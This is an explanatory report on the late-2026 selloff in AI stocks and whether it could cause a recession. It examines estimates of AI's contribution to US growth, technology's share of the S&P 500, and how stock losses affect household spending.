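# Recession and Political Risks after the November 2026 Fall in AI Stocks

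## How AI stocks fell in October and November 2026

In October and November 2026, share prices fell sharply at companies whose value depends heavily on spending on artificial intelligence (AI). These companies include chipmakers such as Nvidia, the cloud companies that fill data centers with Nvidia's chips, and suppliers of memory, optical parts and power equipment. The selloff followed a market peak on 6 October, reached its lowest close on 20 November and had partly reversed by early December. Robert Reich, a former US labor secretary, and others warned that it could cause a recession, meaning a broad decline in economic activity that lasts more than a few months. A committee of economists dates US recessions after the fact, so it can take months after a fall in share prices to learn officially whether a recession came with it.

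Most of the companies involved either build data centers or sell to those who do. Spending on long-lasting assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment is called capital spending. The biggest builders are the hyperscalers, the few very large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which can draw on other profitable businesses. Neoclouds such as CoreWeave and Nebius are newer, smaller companies that rent out AI computing power and usually borrow heavily to build it. The two groups behaved differently during the selloff.

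Reporters followed the fall mainly through three indexes, each of which combines many share prices into one number. The S&P 500 covers about 500 large US companies and weights them by market value, which is the share price multiplied by the number of shares. The largest companies move it most, and by 2026 many of them were AI stocks. Technology companies have more weight in the Nasdaq Composite than in the S&P 500, and less in the Dow Jones Industrial Average, which covers 30 companies. Investors call a drop of 10% from a recent peak a correction and one of 20% or more a bear market.

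### October

The S&P 500 and the Nasdaq both reached records on 6 October. The S&P 500's record was about 7,820, based on ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/19/2026* (2026), which put a later close of 7,175.83 at 8.2% below the record.

The decline was gradual at first. By the end of October the Nasdaq had lost 8% and Nvidia 13%, according to the Boston University economist Kotlikoff (2026), in *Ok to Panic Re an AI/Stock Market Crash?*. Google's shares fell much faster, losing 13%, or about $500 billion in market value, between Thursday morning and Friday afternoon in the last week of the month. The company had disclosed that it had invested another $51 billion in AI in three months and planned to invest more. Kotlikoff took the fall as shareholders telling Google that putting a dollar into AI was as good as shredding ten. That ratio is a little unfair, because it compares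 the whole loss with a single quarter's spending, when investors were also reacting to the larger sums still to come. But the episode shows that by late October investors could punish a company for spending more on AI, even if it could afford to.

### The election and the rout of 5 November

On 3 November the Democrats won the US midterm elections, and investors began to consider whether the new Congress and local opponents would slow data center construction. Technology shares fell broadly the next day. The hyperscalers' shares held up that day but fell on Thursday 5 November.

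Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reported on that session during trading. The Nasdaq 100, an index of the exchange's largest non-financial companies, was on course to lose more than $2 trillion in market value. An index of semiconductor shares was down as much as 11.2%, to its lowest level in more than six months. AMD, Nvidia's main rival in AI chips, had lost 15%, as had Nebius, and CoreWeave had lost 12%. Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Microsoft were down only 2% to 2.5%. Losses extended to companies outside the technology industry that sell to data centers, such as the power equipment maker GE Vernova, which fell about 6%.

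The final count was larger, with S&P 500 companies losing a record $2.9 trillion that day, according to Euronews' *Global stock rout deepens after worst US chip sell-off since 2020* (2026). The S&P 500 and the Nasdaq 100 share many members, so the two sums should not be added together. The Dow fell 1,833 points and the Nasdaq entered a correction, according to International Business Times UK's *Stock Markets Plunge as Dow Sheds 1,833 Points* (2026). Nvidia closed 9.26% lower, which brought its loss of market value since October to nearly $1.4 trillion by the count in Puri's *Nvidia Has Lost Nearly $1.4 Trillion Since Its October Record* (2026).

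Prices then recovered before a second bad week. All three indexes rose over the week of 9 to 13 November, and on 11 November the S&P 500 closed at about 7,619, only 2.5% below its record.

### Nvidia loses its chief executive

On 12 November Nvidia announced that its founder, Jensen Huang, had resigned as president, chief executive and board member with immediate effect. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, became interim chief executive. Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops Friday on Nvidia Fallout But Ends the Week Up* attributed the resignation to the disclosure of an affair with a direct report. The board had already opened an investigation into Huang's relationship with an executive at a Singapore cloud company whom US officials classified as a Chinese spy.

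Nvidia's shares opened as much as 14% lower and closed down 4.34%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as Nvidia CEO exit rattles AI trade* (2026). AMD and Broadcom each gained more than 5%, which suggests that investors first saw Nvidia's problem as an opportunity for its rivals. Both rivals fell about a day later, on 13 November, AMD by 8.8% and Broadcom by 4.8%. José Torres, an economist at the broker Interactive Brokers, attributed the drop to mounting evidence that Nvidia's chips were reaching the wrong hands in China, which could bring tighter rules for every chipmaker. The S&P 500 ended the week at 7,561.67, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed* (2026).

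Nvidia reported strong quarterly results after the close on 17 November. Revenue was $115.8 billion, double that of a year earlier, with about 93% of it from data centers, and net income was $65.3 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). The S&P 500 had fallen in each of the four sessions before the results, and it still fell in each of the three sessions after them. Investors doubted whether Nvidia's customers would earn enough from the chips to keep buying them at that rate, and Nvidia's record sales in the past quarter were little evidence either way.

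Thursday 19 November was also the first day of trading for Anthropic, the AI lab that makes the Claude models. It had sold shares to the public at $83, and the price briefly reached $115. The wider market still fell 2%, with more than 90% of S&P 500 companies down.

### The low of 20 November

The worst close came the next day, when the S&P 500 fell 3.7% to 6,910.39 and the Nasdaq fell 5.28% to 22,617.73, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens* (2026). Nvidia lost 14% after reports that the US Securities and Exchange Commission was examining its accounting. By then its shares had fallen more than 40% from their October peak. AMD, Micron and Broadcom each fell more than 10%. The main indexes in Tokyo and Seoul had each dropped more than 5% overnight, according to Troise and Veiga's *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued* (2026).

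Over the five days the S&P 500 lost 8.6%, the Dow 8% and the Nasdaq 10%. At its low the S&P 500 was 11.6% below its record, which counts as a correction. A bear market is a fall of 20%, which would have taken the index down to about 6,250. Many individual AI stocks, including Nvidia, had fallen by much more than 20%, and CoreWeave and Nebius had already lost at least half their value by 5 November. The S&P 500 was still up about 1% for the year, while the Nasdaq was down nearly 3%.

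More than 70% of the S&P 500's fall from peak to low, measured in index points, happened in that week. The sell-off after the election caused the record one-day dollar loss, but the broad market recovered most of that loss within four trading days.

### Huang's return and the swings that followed

On Monday 23 November, Nvidia announced that Huang would return as chief executive. Its shares rose 31.5%, their biggest one-day gain in more than two decades, according to ABC News' *Global stocks are mixed as AI shares tumble after a retreat* (2026). The S&P 500 gained about 4.7%, judging from the closes of the following days. Nvidia's shares had fallen by more than 40%, so even after this gain they were at least a fifth below their October peak. The reinstatement also raised questions about how Nvidia's board made decisions and how much influence President Trump had over it.

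The relief ended on 24 November, when Nvidia fell 5.9% and Anthropic dropped below the $83 at which it had first sold its shares. The S&P 500 slipped 0.5% although most of the companies in it rose, because a few very large members outweighed the rest. Asian markets, which depend more on chipmaking, fell much further on the 25th. South Korea's Kospi lost 6.2%, Taiwan's main index 5% and Japan's Nikkei 2.8%, and the Shanghai Composite reached its lowest level in more than a year. In New York that day, the S&P 500 was down 3.2% at one point but finished only 0.3% lower, at 7,182.78, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 11/25/2026* (2026).

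The market rose 1.6% in the shortened session after Thanksgiving. That completed its strongest week in more than a year, according to *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week* (Troise, 2026). But *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq were still on course for their worst November since 2008.

Prices kept rising into December, and the S&P 500 closed at about 7,406 on the 3rd. AI stocks fell again on Friday 4 December. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) cited media reports that OpenAI had ended November with annualized revenue of about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal target for the quarter. Nvidia lost 7.8% that day. Senators had questioned Huang the day before about the suspected diversion of chips to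 China, and the news site Semafor reported that Nvidia would probably miss the deadline for filing its quarterly report with the regulator.

| Close | S&P 500 | Nasdaq Composite | Dow | S&P 500 below its 6 October record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November | 7,592.40 | 25,366.09 | 52,297.09 | 3% |
| 13 November | 7,561.67 | 25,136.27 | 52,347.55 | 3% |
| 19 November | 7,175.83 | 23,879.20 | 49,097.06 | 8% |
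| 20 November | 6,910.39 | 22,617.73 | 48,147.33 | 12% |
| 25 November | 7,182.78 | 23,585.80 | 50,182.95 | 8% |
| 27 November | 7,298.34 | 24,129.50 | 50,780.64 | 7% |
| 4 December | 7,297.07 | 24,186.78 | 50,760.79 | 7% |

By 4 December, the S&P 500 had regained a little over two-fifths of what it lost between the peak and the low. A day earlier, it had regained more than half.

### The $9 trillion figure

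A widely repeated figure puts the loss across the world's stock markets at about $9 trillion, but its origin is unclear. It appears in Press TV's *Global stock markets lose nearly $9 trillion as AI selloff rattles investors* (2026), published on 21 November. Press TV is Iran's state broadcaster. It is not a usual source for market data, and the Iranian government is in open conflict with the United States. The headline and summary don't attribute the figure to a bank or news agency, or give the markets and dates it covers. The summary mentions the sharpest weekly fall in US stocks in more than 18 months, so the figure may cover only the week of 16 to 20 November, but it could equally run from the October peak.

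Other totals from those weeks make a loss of about $9 trillion at the low plausible, but they don't confirm it. The S&P 500 companies alone lost $2.9 trillion in one day, and International Business Times' *AI Stocks Lose $6 Trillion. Pension Funds Face Hidden Exposure Risks* (2026) already put the loss on AI stocks at $6 trillion on 16 November, before the worst of the selling. The $9 trillion figure is reasonable as an order of magnitude but too uncertain to use in further calculations.

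How much of the loss world markets had regained by early December depends on the missing starting date. If they had moved exactly as the S&P 500 did, by 4 December they would have regained about $4 trillion of a loss counted from the October peak, or about $5 trillion of a loss counted over the one week. Both numbers are probably too high, because the Asian indexes fell heavily again on 25 November.

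Market value is the latest share price multiplied by the number of shares in existence, including the great majority that nobody sold that day. The $9 trillion loss therefore made shareholders poorer on paper, but no one paid out that amount. Its effect on the economy depends on what shareholders, and the companies whose shares they hold, do differently as a result.

### What reporters and analysts blamed

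It is easy to explain a day's trading after the fact, but several explanations recurred often enough through October and November to take seriously.

The most persistent explanation was doubt about returns. The Associated Press's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) described the underlying worry as whether AI can yield enough profit and productivity to justify the money going into chips and data centers. Google's fall in October and the reaction to OpenAI's revenue in December both fit this explanation well.

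A related worry was financing, especially for the neoclouds. US interest rates had risen in late summer, making it more expensive to borrow for construction, and on 5 November the price of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached a record. Neoclouds fell by 12% to 15% that day, while hyperscalers fell by about 2%. Investors could have been selling the companies that most needed to borrow, or the stocks that had risen most.

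After the election, analysts also cited limits on data center construction as a reason for the fall. The bank UBS estimated that pauses in building could put at risk around 30% of the data center capacity the United States was expected to add in 2028. Bruce Zaro of Granite Wealth Management, an investment firm in Massachusetts, expected that the many sites still without permits would have difficulty getting them. The timing of the rout, on 4 and 5 November, supports this explanation. The quick recovery the week after counts somewhat against it, since the election result had not changed.

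Nvidia's troubles are the clearest trigger for market moves on particular days, because its shares reacted so sharply to news about Huang. People disagreed about how much those troubles mattered for other companies. Jed Ellerbroek of Argent Capital Management argued on the day of the resignation that customers would switch to other suppliers if Nvidia stumbled and that "the demand for the chips is not going down." AMD and Broadcom's gains that afternoon supported this view, but the whole chip sector fell over the following week.

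Lastly, traders spent November expecting the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to raise interest rates in December, and higher rates tend to push down the price of all shares. This explains the general pressure on AI stocks better than it explains their worst days. AI stocks dropped on both 20 November and 4 December even though the yield on 10-year government bonds fell on those days, which should have helped shares.

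Some of the movement, including part of the drop to 6,910, may have reflected who owned AI stocks in November more than anything new about AI. Andrew Slimmon, a portfolio manager at Morgan Stanley, said of the late-November rebound that "fast money", meaning short-term investors who often trade with borrowed funds, had sold so many technology shares that it might now have to buy back in as prices rose. If so, forced selling by the same investors had probably deepened the earlier fall.

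## Robert Reich's warning and how dependent the US economy is on AI

Robert Reich, labor secretary under President Clinton in the 1990s, is now professor emeritus of public policy at Berkeley. He writes mainly about inequality and corporate power, in books and in a daily newsletter on Substack. By the time of the selloff, he had been warning about an AI bubble for a year.

### Reich's argument

Reich (2026) published his November warning, *The Anthropic Bubble*, on the evening of the 19th, after Anthropic's first day of trading. He objected to "this increasing amalgam of high-risk AI and high-risk finance" and wrote that the share offering "should be booed on Main Street."

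According to figures attributed to Reich, AI supplied nearly half of recent US economic growth, and technology companies made up over half of the value of the S&P 500. If both figures are right, trouble in AI would hurt the whole economy. Reich argues that AI companies are already risky businesses and that the way they raise money adds to the risk. When they go public, some of that risk passes from professional investors to ordinary savers. Regulators could in principle monitor these risks, but Reich has "zero confidence" that the Trump administration will. A fall in AI stocks could therefore end in a recession, with strained lenders and a public angrier at the industry.

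Reich's earlier warnings reached similar conclusions by different arguments. In an October 2025 article for Common Dreams, a progressive news site, he described how bubbles usually end: late buyers hold worthless shares, borrowers go broke along with whoever insured them, and governments may have to rescue the largest. His *Who's Gonna Buy All the AI Stuff?* (July 2026) argued that AI would destroy so many jobs that too few people could afford what it produced. That is nearly the opposite worry, since it requires AI to succeed at replacing workers, while his November argument requires only risky finance and poor supervision.

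Whether the administration would supervise the industry properly is a political judgment that can't be settled with numbers. The rest of the argument depends heavily on the two figures for the economy's reliance on AI, which can be checked.

### How to calculate a contribution to growth

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of what a country produces in a given period. Statisticians usually measure it by adding up spending:

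GDP = consumption + investment + government purchases + exports − imports

GDP growth is the sum of the contributions from these categories. A category's contribution, in percentage points, is approximately its initial share of GDP multiplied by its growth rate, so a small category can contribute a lot if it grows fast enough.

For example, if spending on AI equipment and buildings is worth 4% of GDP and grows by 25% in a year, it adds 4% × 25% = 1.0 percentage point to GDP growth. If the whole economy grew by 2.2%, AI's share of that growth would be 1.0 ÷ 2.2, or about 45%.

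But much of the equipment in a US data center comes from abroad. When an American company buys an imported server for $100,000, investment and imports both rise by $100,000. GDP doesn't change, because the formula adds investment and subtracts imports. Imports don't themselves reduce GDP; the subtraction only removes foreign production that was counted in investment. Only the domestic part of the work, such as pouring the concrete and wiring the building, adds to GDP.

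If 60% of the increase in the example was imported, AI's contribution falls from 1.0 point to 0.4, and its share of growth falls from 45% to 18%. The higher figure is AI's share of the growth in spending, and the lower one is its share of the growth in production. The lower figure is more relevant to a warning about American jobs and incomes.

Weak growth in the rest of the economy also makes AI look more important, even if AI spending is no higher. In the figures used by Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, US GDP grew by 2.2% over the year to the fourth quarter of 2025 but at an annualized rate of only 1.4% in that quarter. A contribution of 1.0 point from AI would be 45% of the first figure and 71% of the second.

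Also, some categories subtract from growth, so the shares of those that add to it can sum to more than 100%. If AI accounts for nearly half of growth, the other categories that add to it can together account for more than the remaining half.

### Estimates of AI's share of growth

The best-known estimate, which is also the highest, comes from Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who had chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers. In 2025 he calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US growth in the first half of that year. This category was about 4% of GDP and included ordinary business software and office computers as well as AI. Furman did not subtract imports, and slow growth in those six months also raised the percentage.

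People left out these qualifications as they repeated the number. Inequality Media, the video group Reich co-founded, said AI data centers and other infrastructure accounted for 92% of growth in 2025. But the figure covers only half a year and includes all information technology, not just AI.

Naroff's *AI will drive the economy in 2026, for better or worse* (2026) put AI's share over the same six months at about a quarter. Most of the gap between this and Furman's 92% must come from what each counted, because both were describing the same economy. The forecasting firm Pantheon Macroeconomics put the share at nearly a fifth for late 2025.

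"Nearly half" has support for 2025 as a whole. EconoFact, a site where academic economists explain policy questions, reported estimates that the boom in AI hardware and software accounted for "around 1% of GDP growth in 2025". This almost certainly means one percentage point, because a hundredth of growth would be far too small. One point is 45% of the year's 2.2 points of growth.

Estimates published during 2026 vary just as widely. In August, PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026) reported that AI-related developments could be driving around one-third of growth. In November, Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, estimated that AI-related investment was adding about 1.3 percentage points to growth, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth*. That would be nearly half of growth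 if the economy was expanding at 2.7% to 2.9%, and well over half if it was still expanding at 2.2%.

| Estimate | Period | What it counts | AI's share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furman's 2025 calculation | First half of 2025 | All information-processing equipment and software, including imports | 92% |
| Naroff | First half of 2025 | Spending related to AI | About 25% |
| EconoFact | 2025 | AI hardware and software; about 1 point | About 45% of 2.2% growth |
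| PYMNTS | Reported August 2026 | AI-related developments | About 33% |
| Slok, via EconoTimes | Reported November 2026 | AI-related investment; about 1.3 points | 45% to 59%, for growth of 2.9% to 2.2% |

Reich's figure is toward the upper end of this range, so it has some support. But the higher estimates are hard to reconcile with the share of equipment that is imported. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) assumed that 75% of the recent increase in data center investment came from abroad. The proportion was close to 90% for computers, 80% for communications equipment and only about 10% for construction, and Furman thought the trade data pointed to an even higher total. With 75% imported instead of 60%, AI's contribution in the worked example would fall to 0.25 percentage points, or 11% of growth. Bivens also thinks the effect of AI capital spending on growth is overstated.

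### What growth would have been without AI

Even if AI did account for 45% of 2.2% economic growth, the economy would not necessarily have grown by only 1.2% without it, because the rest of the economy would have behaved differently.

Interest rates are the main reason. By 2026 the US economy was already at what the Federal Reserve considers full employment, and inflation was above the Fed's target. When AI companies add demand to an economy in that position, the Fed keeps interest rates higher than it otherwise would, and people build fewer houses. Without the AI boom, rates would have been lower and some other activity, such as homebuilding, would have gone ahead. Electricians and construction crews who spent the year on data centers could have worked on other projects.

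Investment figures show signs of this. Furman noted in November 2026 that business investment had reached its highest share of GDP since 1982. But private investment other than computers, communications equipment and data centers had fallen from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. After adjusting for costs, spending on nonresidential construction other than data centers and power was down 13% in a year. Factory construction was down 22%.

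Three days after the market peak, Phillips (2026) described the same divide in *AI vs. the rest of the economy* as a chasm between the breakneck growth of the AI economy and slower growth elsewhere. One interpretation, which supports Reich's argument, is that the rest of the economy was weak and AI was holding it up. Another is that AI was part of the reason the rest was weak. Both are probably true to some extent. AI doesn't explain the whole decline, because offices had been losing tenants to remote work and factory construction was falling from a high that federal subsidies had encouraged.

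To estimate what would have happened without AI, Furman used FRB/US, a 284-equation model of how the parts of the economy respond to each other. Federal Reserve staff have used it for forecasting and policy analysis since 1996. He compared the actual economy with one in which investment in data centers and their equipment had stayed on its 2015–2022 trend. Actual investment began to rise above that trend in mid-2024, and by the third quarter of 2026 it was higher by 1.3% of GDP. Imported equipment made up about 1 percentage point of that difference.

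In the model, the buildout alone had raised GDP by about 0.3% and lowered the unemployment rate by about 0.1 percentage point. Furman then added the accompanying rise in share prices, which makes households richer and more willing to spend. Together, the buildout and the rise in share prices had raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered the unemployment rate by about 0.3 percentage points.

Those effects on the level of GDP built up over a little more than two years, during which an economy growing at 2.2% a year would have expanded by about 5%. On that basis, the buildout accounts for roughly 6% of growth, and the buildout and the stock market together for roughly 12%. The second percentage is rougher, because share prices started rising well before mid-2024. Both are far below "nearly half", and both come from Furman, who also produced the 92% figure. His two results are consistent because in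 2025 he added up purchases, while in 2026 he estimated how different the economy would have been without them.

The lower result deserves more weight as a measure of dependence, but Furman cautioned that it came from "just one model, not the definitive truth". The model assumes that the Fed responds to a stronger economy in its usual way. It also leaves out any productivity gains from AI, of which Furman saw small and debatable signs, so it may understate how much the economy depends on AI. And because the model was estimated on decades of ordinary data, it may be a poor guide to a financial panic, the part of Reich's warning that these figures don't cover.

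AI's share of economic growth also makes it sound like a larger part of the economy than it is. By the autumn of 2026, companies were spending about $840 billion a year on data centers and their equipment, or roughly 2.5% of GDP. The contribution to growth depends on how much that spending *increases*. If companies spent the same amount the following year, AI investment's share of growth would fall from nearly half to zero, even though hundreds of thousands of people might still be working on the same sites.

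### How much of the S&P 500 is technology

The claim that technology companies made up over half of the S&P 500 is hard to verify because there is no agreed list of technology companies.

The index's official information technology sector made up roughly one-third of its total value in late 2025, up from 22% when ChatGPT came out three years earlier. Reich's figure is well above that, though the sector's share may have been higher by October 2026. The sector leaves out several companies that most people would call technology companies. Alphabet and Meta are in communication services, with telephone companies and film studios, and Amazon is in the same sector as carmakers and restaurants.

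Adding Alphabet, Amazon and Meta back raises technology's share considerably. Alphabet was worth about $3.8 trillion before its fall in late October, judging from the percentage and dollar amount it lost. That was between 5% and 6% of the whole index, which was worth about $68 trillion in July. With Amazon and Meta as well, technology's share is probably between 40% and 50%. An increase in the official sector's share during 2026 could then have taken the total past half. "Over half" is therefore defensible for technology in the everyday sense, though not for the official sector.

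Another approach is to count only the largest companies. AllMind AI's *If AI is a bubble, the economy will pop with it*, an undated automated news summary, puts the "Magnificent Seven" (Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Nvidia, Meta and Tesla) at 36% of the S&P 500. That is a weak source, but a rough check against better data gives a fairly close figure. According to Furman, seven companies tied to the AI buildout produced about two-fifths of the rise in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT's launch. Their own value more than tripled while the rest of the market rose by about half. These figures imply that the seven ended up with about a quarter of the whole US stock market, or roughly 30% of the S&P 500. Furman's seven may not be exactly the Magnificent Seven, so the two results needn't match.

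Reich's October 2025 article relied on figures that credited AI-related shares with 75% of the returns of the biggest US corporations, 80% of their earnings growth and 90% of the growth in their capital spending. Like the two-fifths of GDP growth, these are shares of an increase, so they can be very high while AI's share of the total is much lower.

In *Pop! Goes the Bubble*, Krugman (2026), a Nobel laureate in economics, counted AI-related companies instead of technology companies and put them at "almost half the S&P 500" just before the plunge. The small difference between "almost half" and "over half" could easily come from a few companies appearing on only one of the lists.

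The broadest count, which is larger than either, comes from *The $42 Trillion AI Economy* (Hoffman, 2026), written for BestBrokers, a site that compares brokers. Hoffman classified 218 of the index's 503 constituents as directly exposed to AI. They were worth $42.4 trillion in July 2026, or 62% of the index. Many of them, including utilities and industrial suppliers, aren't ordinarily considered technology companies. The count also includes the full market value of every company, even an electricity company that sells only some of its power to data centers, so the 62% is best treated as an upper limit.

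The definition matters for interpreting the selloff. If all the other companies had stayed level, the average fall among AI stocks needed to produce the S&P 500's 11.6% drop would have been quite different under each definition:

| Definition | Share of the S&P 500 | Average fall needed |
|---|---|---|
| Official technology sector, late 2025 | About 33% | 35% |
| Magnificent Seven, from AllMind AI | 36% | 32% |
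| AI-related companies, from Krugman | Almost half (taken as 48%) | 24% |
| All companies exposed to AI, from Hoffman | 62% | 19% |

The other companies also fell. More than 90% of the stocks in the index dropped on 19 November, so the true average fall for AI stocks was smaller than these numbers, whichever definition is used. The table still shows why savers who had never chosen to invest in AI lost money on it. Anyone who put $100 into an ordinary S&P 500 fund in early October put between a third and three-fifths of it into companies tied to AI.

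That money was also more concentrated than in the last technology bubble. The ten largest companies made up 38% to 41% of the index in January 2026, compared with 25% to 27% in 2000, according to oriongemini's personal newsletter, *The Number Is Going Up*.

None of these percentages measures AI's share of the economy, because a company's market value reflects what investors expect it to earn worldwide over many years, whereas GDP is what the US produces in a single year. Krugman compared the two using the "Buffett indicator", the ratio of the total value of US stocks to GDP. At the end of September 2026 it was well above its level at the peak of the dotcom bubble, and AI-related companies accounted for most of its rise over the previous few years. Krugman took this as a sign of a bubble but admitted he was less confident than he had been about housing twenty years earlier, because AI is a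 radically new technology.

Reich was right that American investors were heavily exposed to AI, and "over half" and "almost half" are both close enough to support that point. The figure of "nearly half of growth" supports his warning less well. It is a reasonable estimate of AI's share of spending growth, but most of the equipment was made abroad. In the best available estimate, the economy would have been only slightly smaller without the boom, and about half of that difference came from share prices rather than construction. The stock market may therefore be the more important of Reich's two kinds of dependence, and the damage it can do depends on how much households cut spending when their shares lose value.

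## How falling share prices reduce household spending

People tend to spend more when their shares or homes rise in value and less when they fall, which economists call the wealth effect. For shares, most estimates are that yearly spending changes by 1 to 5 cents for every dollar gained or lost. American households own at least $40 trillion of shares, so a fall in share prices can reduce yearly spending by $100 billion or more.

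### Why shareholders cut back, and how quickly

When share prices rise, people's savings grow without effort, so they feel less need to save from their pay. Kathy Bostjancic, chief economist at the insurer Nationwide, described this effect in Marketplace's *A falling stock market could put a dent in consumer spending* (2026). After a fall, people have to save more to reach the same goal. *Are stock market valuations fuelling US consumption?* (Bigot and Espic, 2026), written for the French central bank, adds that wealthier households can borrow more easily and need less emergency savings. Both advantages shrink when share prices fall.

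Household spending falls by only a few cents for each dollar lost on shares because people spread the loss over many years. Suppose a couple with 25 years of retirement ahead of them lose $50,000 on their shares. Ignoring interest, they can make up for it by spending $2,000 less each year, which is 4 cents for each dollar lost. Younger people can spread a loss over more years, and a billionaire may not need to cut spending at all.

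Households also take time to cut their spending. Many people don't check their retirement accounts often, and those who do may wait to see whether prices recover. In spring 2022, BNN Bloomberg reported that investors had lost trillions of dollars on shares while retail sales were still growing at a solid pace. An expert it quoted attributed this to a lag. Most estimates therefore cover a year or two, and a fall that reverses within weeks should reduce spending much less.

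### Who owns the shares

Shares made up a record 33% of household wealth at the end of 2025, compared with about 27% at the peak of the dotcom boom in early 2000, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026). The figures for the richest 1% in Bloomberg Government's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026) suggest that total household wealth was around $174 trillion at the end of 2025, which would put households' shares at about $57 trillion. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute uses a lower figure of $40 trillion, which probably leaves out some of the shares that people own through funds and retirement accounts.

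Share ownership is common but very unequal. In the Federal Reserve's 2022 survey of family finances, 58% of families owned shares in some form, mostly through retirement accounts and mutual funds. But among families in the bottom half that owned any, the median holding was only $12,600 (Beren, 2026, *58% of Americans Own Stocks*). The proportion of families that own individual companies' shares directly fell from 21% in 2022 to 19% in 2025, although their typical holding rose 83% to $30,000 (Beren, 2026, *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025*).

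The richest 10% of households own more than 87% of all shares and mutual funds. That figure comes from a weak source, marcus's forum post *Richest 1% Has More Than The 90% At The Bottom, In USA*, which copies an April 2026 news article about Federal Reserve data.

Spending is concentrated too, though less so. Economist Mark Zandi estimated that the top 10% of earners accounted for nearly half of US consumer spending in the second quarter of 2025, according to CBS News. The New York Fed's *Tracking the K‑Shaped Economy* found that households earning more than $125,000 drove the growth in retail spending since 2023. In a later post on the bank's blog, Liberty Street Economics (2026), researchers linked the gap in spending mainly to differences in inflation and wealth, especially financial wealth, and asked whether a market correction could therefore hurt retail sales.

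If Zandi is right, the top tenth spend roughly $11 trillion a year, so a drop of less than 1% in their spending would take $100 billion out of the economy.

### How economists estimate the effect

The traditional method is to look for a stable relationship between spending, income and wealth over several decades. Beach, Gamber and Moran (2025), in *Wealth Heterogeneity and Consumer Spending*, a Federal Reserve staff note, started from this equation:

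C = α(Y − T) + βW + T

C is consumer spending, Y is income after tax, T is government benefits and W is household wealth. The equation assumes that each year people spend all of their benefits, a fraction α of their other income and a fraction β of their wealth. Data from 1964 to 2011 give estimates of 65 cents per dollar for α and 3.5 cents per dollar for β.

That 3.5 cents is an average across all types of wealth. Beach and her co-authors' separate estimates were just over 1 cent for shares and just over 5 cents for real estate.

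Good economic news can raise share prices and spending at the same time, so this method may attribute to the stock market spending that would have happened anyway. *Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy* (Chodorow-Reich, Nenov and Simsek, 2021) avoids this problem by comparing parts of the United States where residents own a lot of shares with parts where they own few. When the national market rose, employment and pay grew more in the areas with more share ownership. The growth was in industries that depend on local customers, such as restaurants, and not in those that sell to the whole country, as one would expect if local shareholders were spending more. The results implied 3.2 cents of extra spending for each additional dollar of share wealth.

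Forecasters' figures vary even more. The consulting firm RSM used 1.2 to 1.7 cents in one commentary and about 0.8 cents in another version of almost the same text. *AI capex and the 'wealth effect' from tech stocks* (Edwards, 2026) reports Pantheon Macroeconomics' estimate that households' holdings in the Magnificent Seven grew by $3.8 trillion in 2025 and that this added 0.3 percentage points to GDP growth. That works out at a little over 2 cents. The forecasting firm Oxford Economics has the highest figure, 5 cents, up from less than 2 cents in 2010 (Fortune, 2025).

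Economists also disagree about whether the effect is getting stronger. Beach and colleagues found that the average effect for all wealth fell from 3.3 cents per dollar before 2012 to 2.7 cents afterwards, because more of the wealth belonged to people who spend little of it. *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption*, an Atlanta Fed paper by Mitra and Rapach (2026), found that spending had become more responsive to the stock market. These two results are compatible, since households can spend fewer cents per dollar and still react more to a 10% fall in prices if they own far more shares. The rise that Oxford Economics reports is harder to reconcile with the Fed note by Beach and colleagues, because both measure spending per dollar of wealth.

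### Why losses on housing count for more

Much of the difference between how share prices and house prices affect spending comes from who owns the assets. Beach and colleagues estimated that the top fifth of households by income spend 0.8 cents of each extra dollar of wealth, while everyone else spends 7.5 cents. The top fifth hold most shares. Other households have more of their wealth in their homes, so a fall in house prices affects people who are much more likely to cut their spending.

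This explains almost half of the gap. The note suggests the rest could come from differences in the cost of buying and selling, or in how long gains and losses last.

The same numbers give a rough check on the estimates for shares. Applying 0.8 cents to the 87% of shares that the richest tenth own and 7.5 cents to the rest gives an average of about 1.7 cents. The groups don't match exactly, because one is a tenth and the other a fifth, but the result suggests that 2 cents is a sensible middle estimate and 5 cents is probably too high.

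### Bivens's calculation

Bivens worked through a larger fall than the one in November in the Economic Policy Institute's *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S.*, written earlier in 2026. It starts from the price-to-earnings ratio, the price investors pay for each dollar of a company's yearly profit. Bivens put the ratio for the whole market at 40, higher than in 1929, and asked what would happen if it fell to 30, slightly above its average from 1989 to 2019. (A level of 40 almost certainly refers to the version that averages ten years of profits. The ordinary ratio was lower.)

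1. If profits stay the same, a fall from 40 to 30 means that share prices fall by a quarter.
2. Households own about $40 trillion of shares, so they lose $10 trillion.
3. At 2 cents per dollar, they spend $200 billion less a year.
4. That is about 0.65% of GDP.

Bivens thought this would be a heavy drag on growth but probably would not push an otherwise healthy economy into recession. The drag in any one year would be smaller if prices took longer than a year to fall, or if part of the adjustment came from rising profits. Using a broader count of household holdings, $57 trillion instead of $40 trillion, raises the loss to about $14 trillion and the cut in spending to about 0.9% of GDP.

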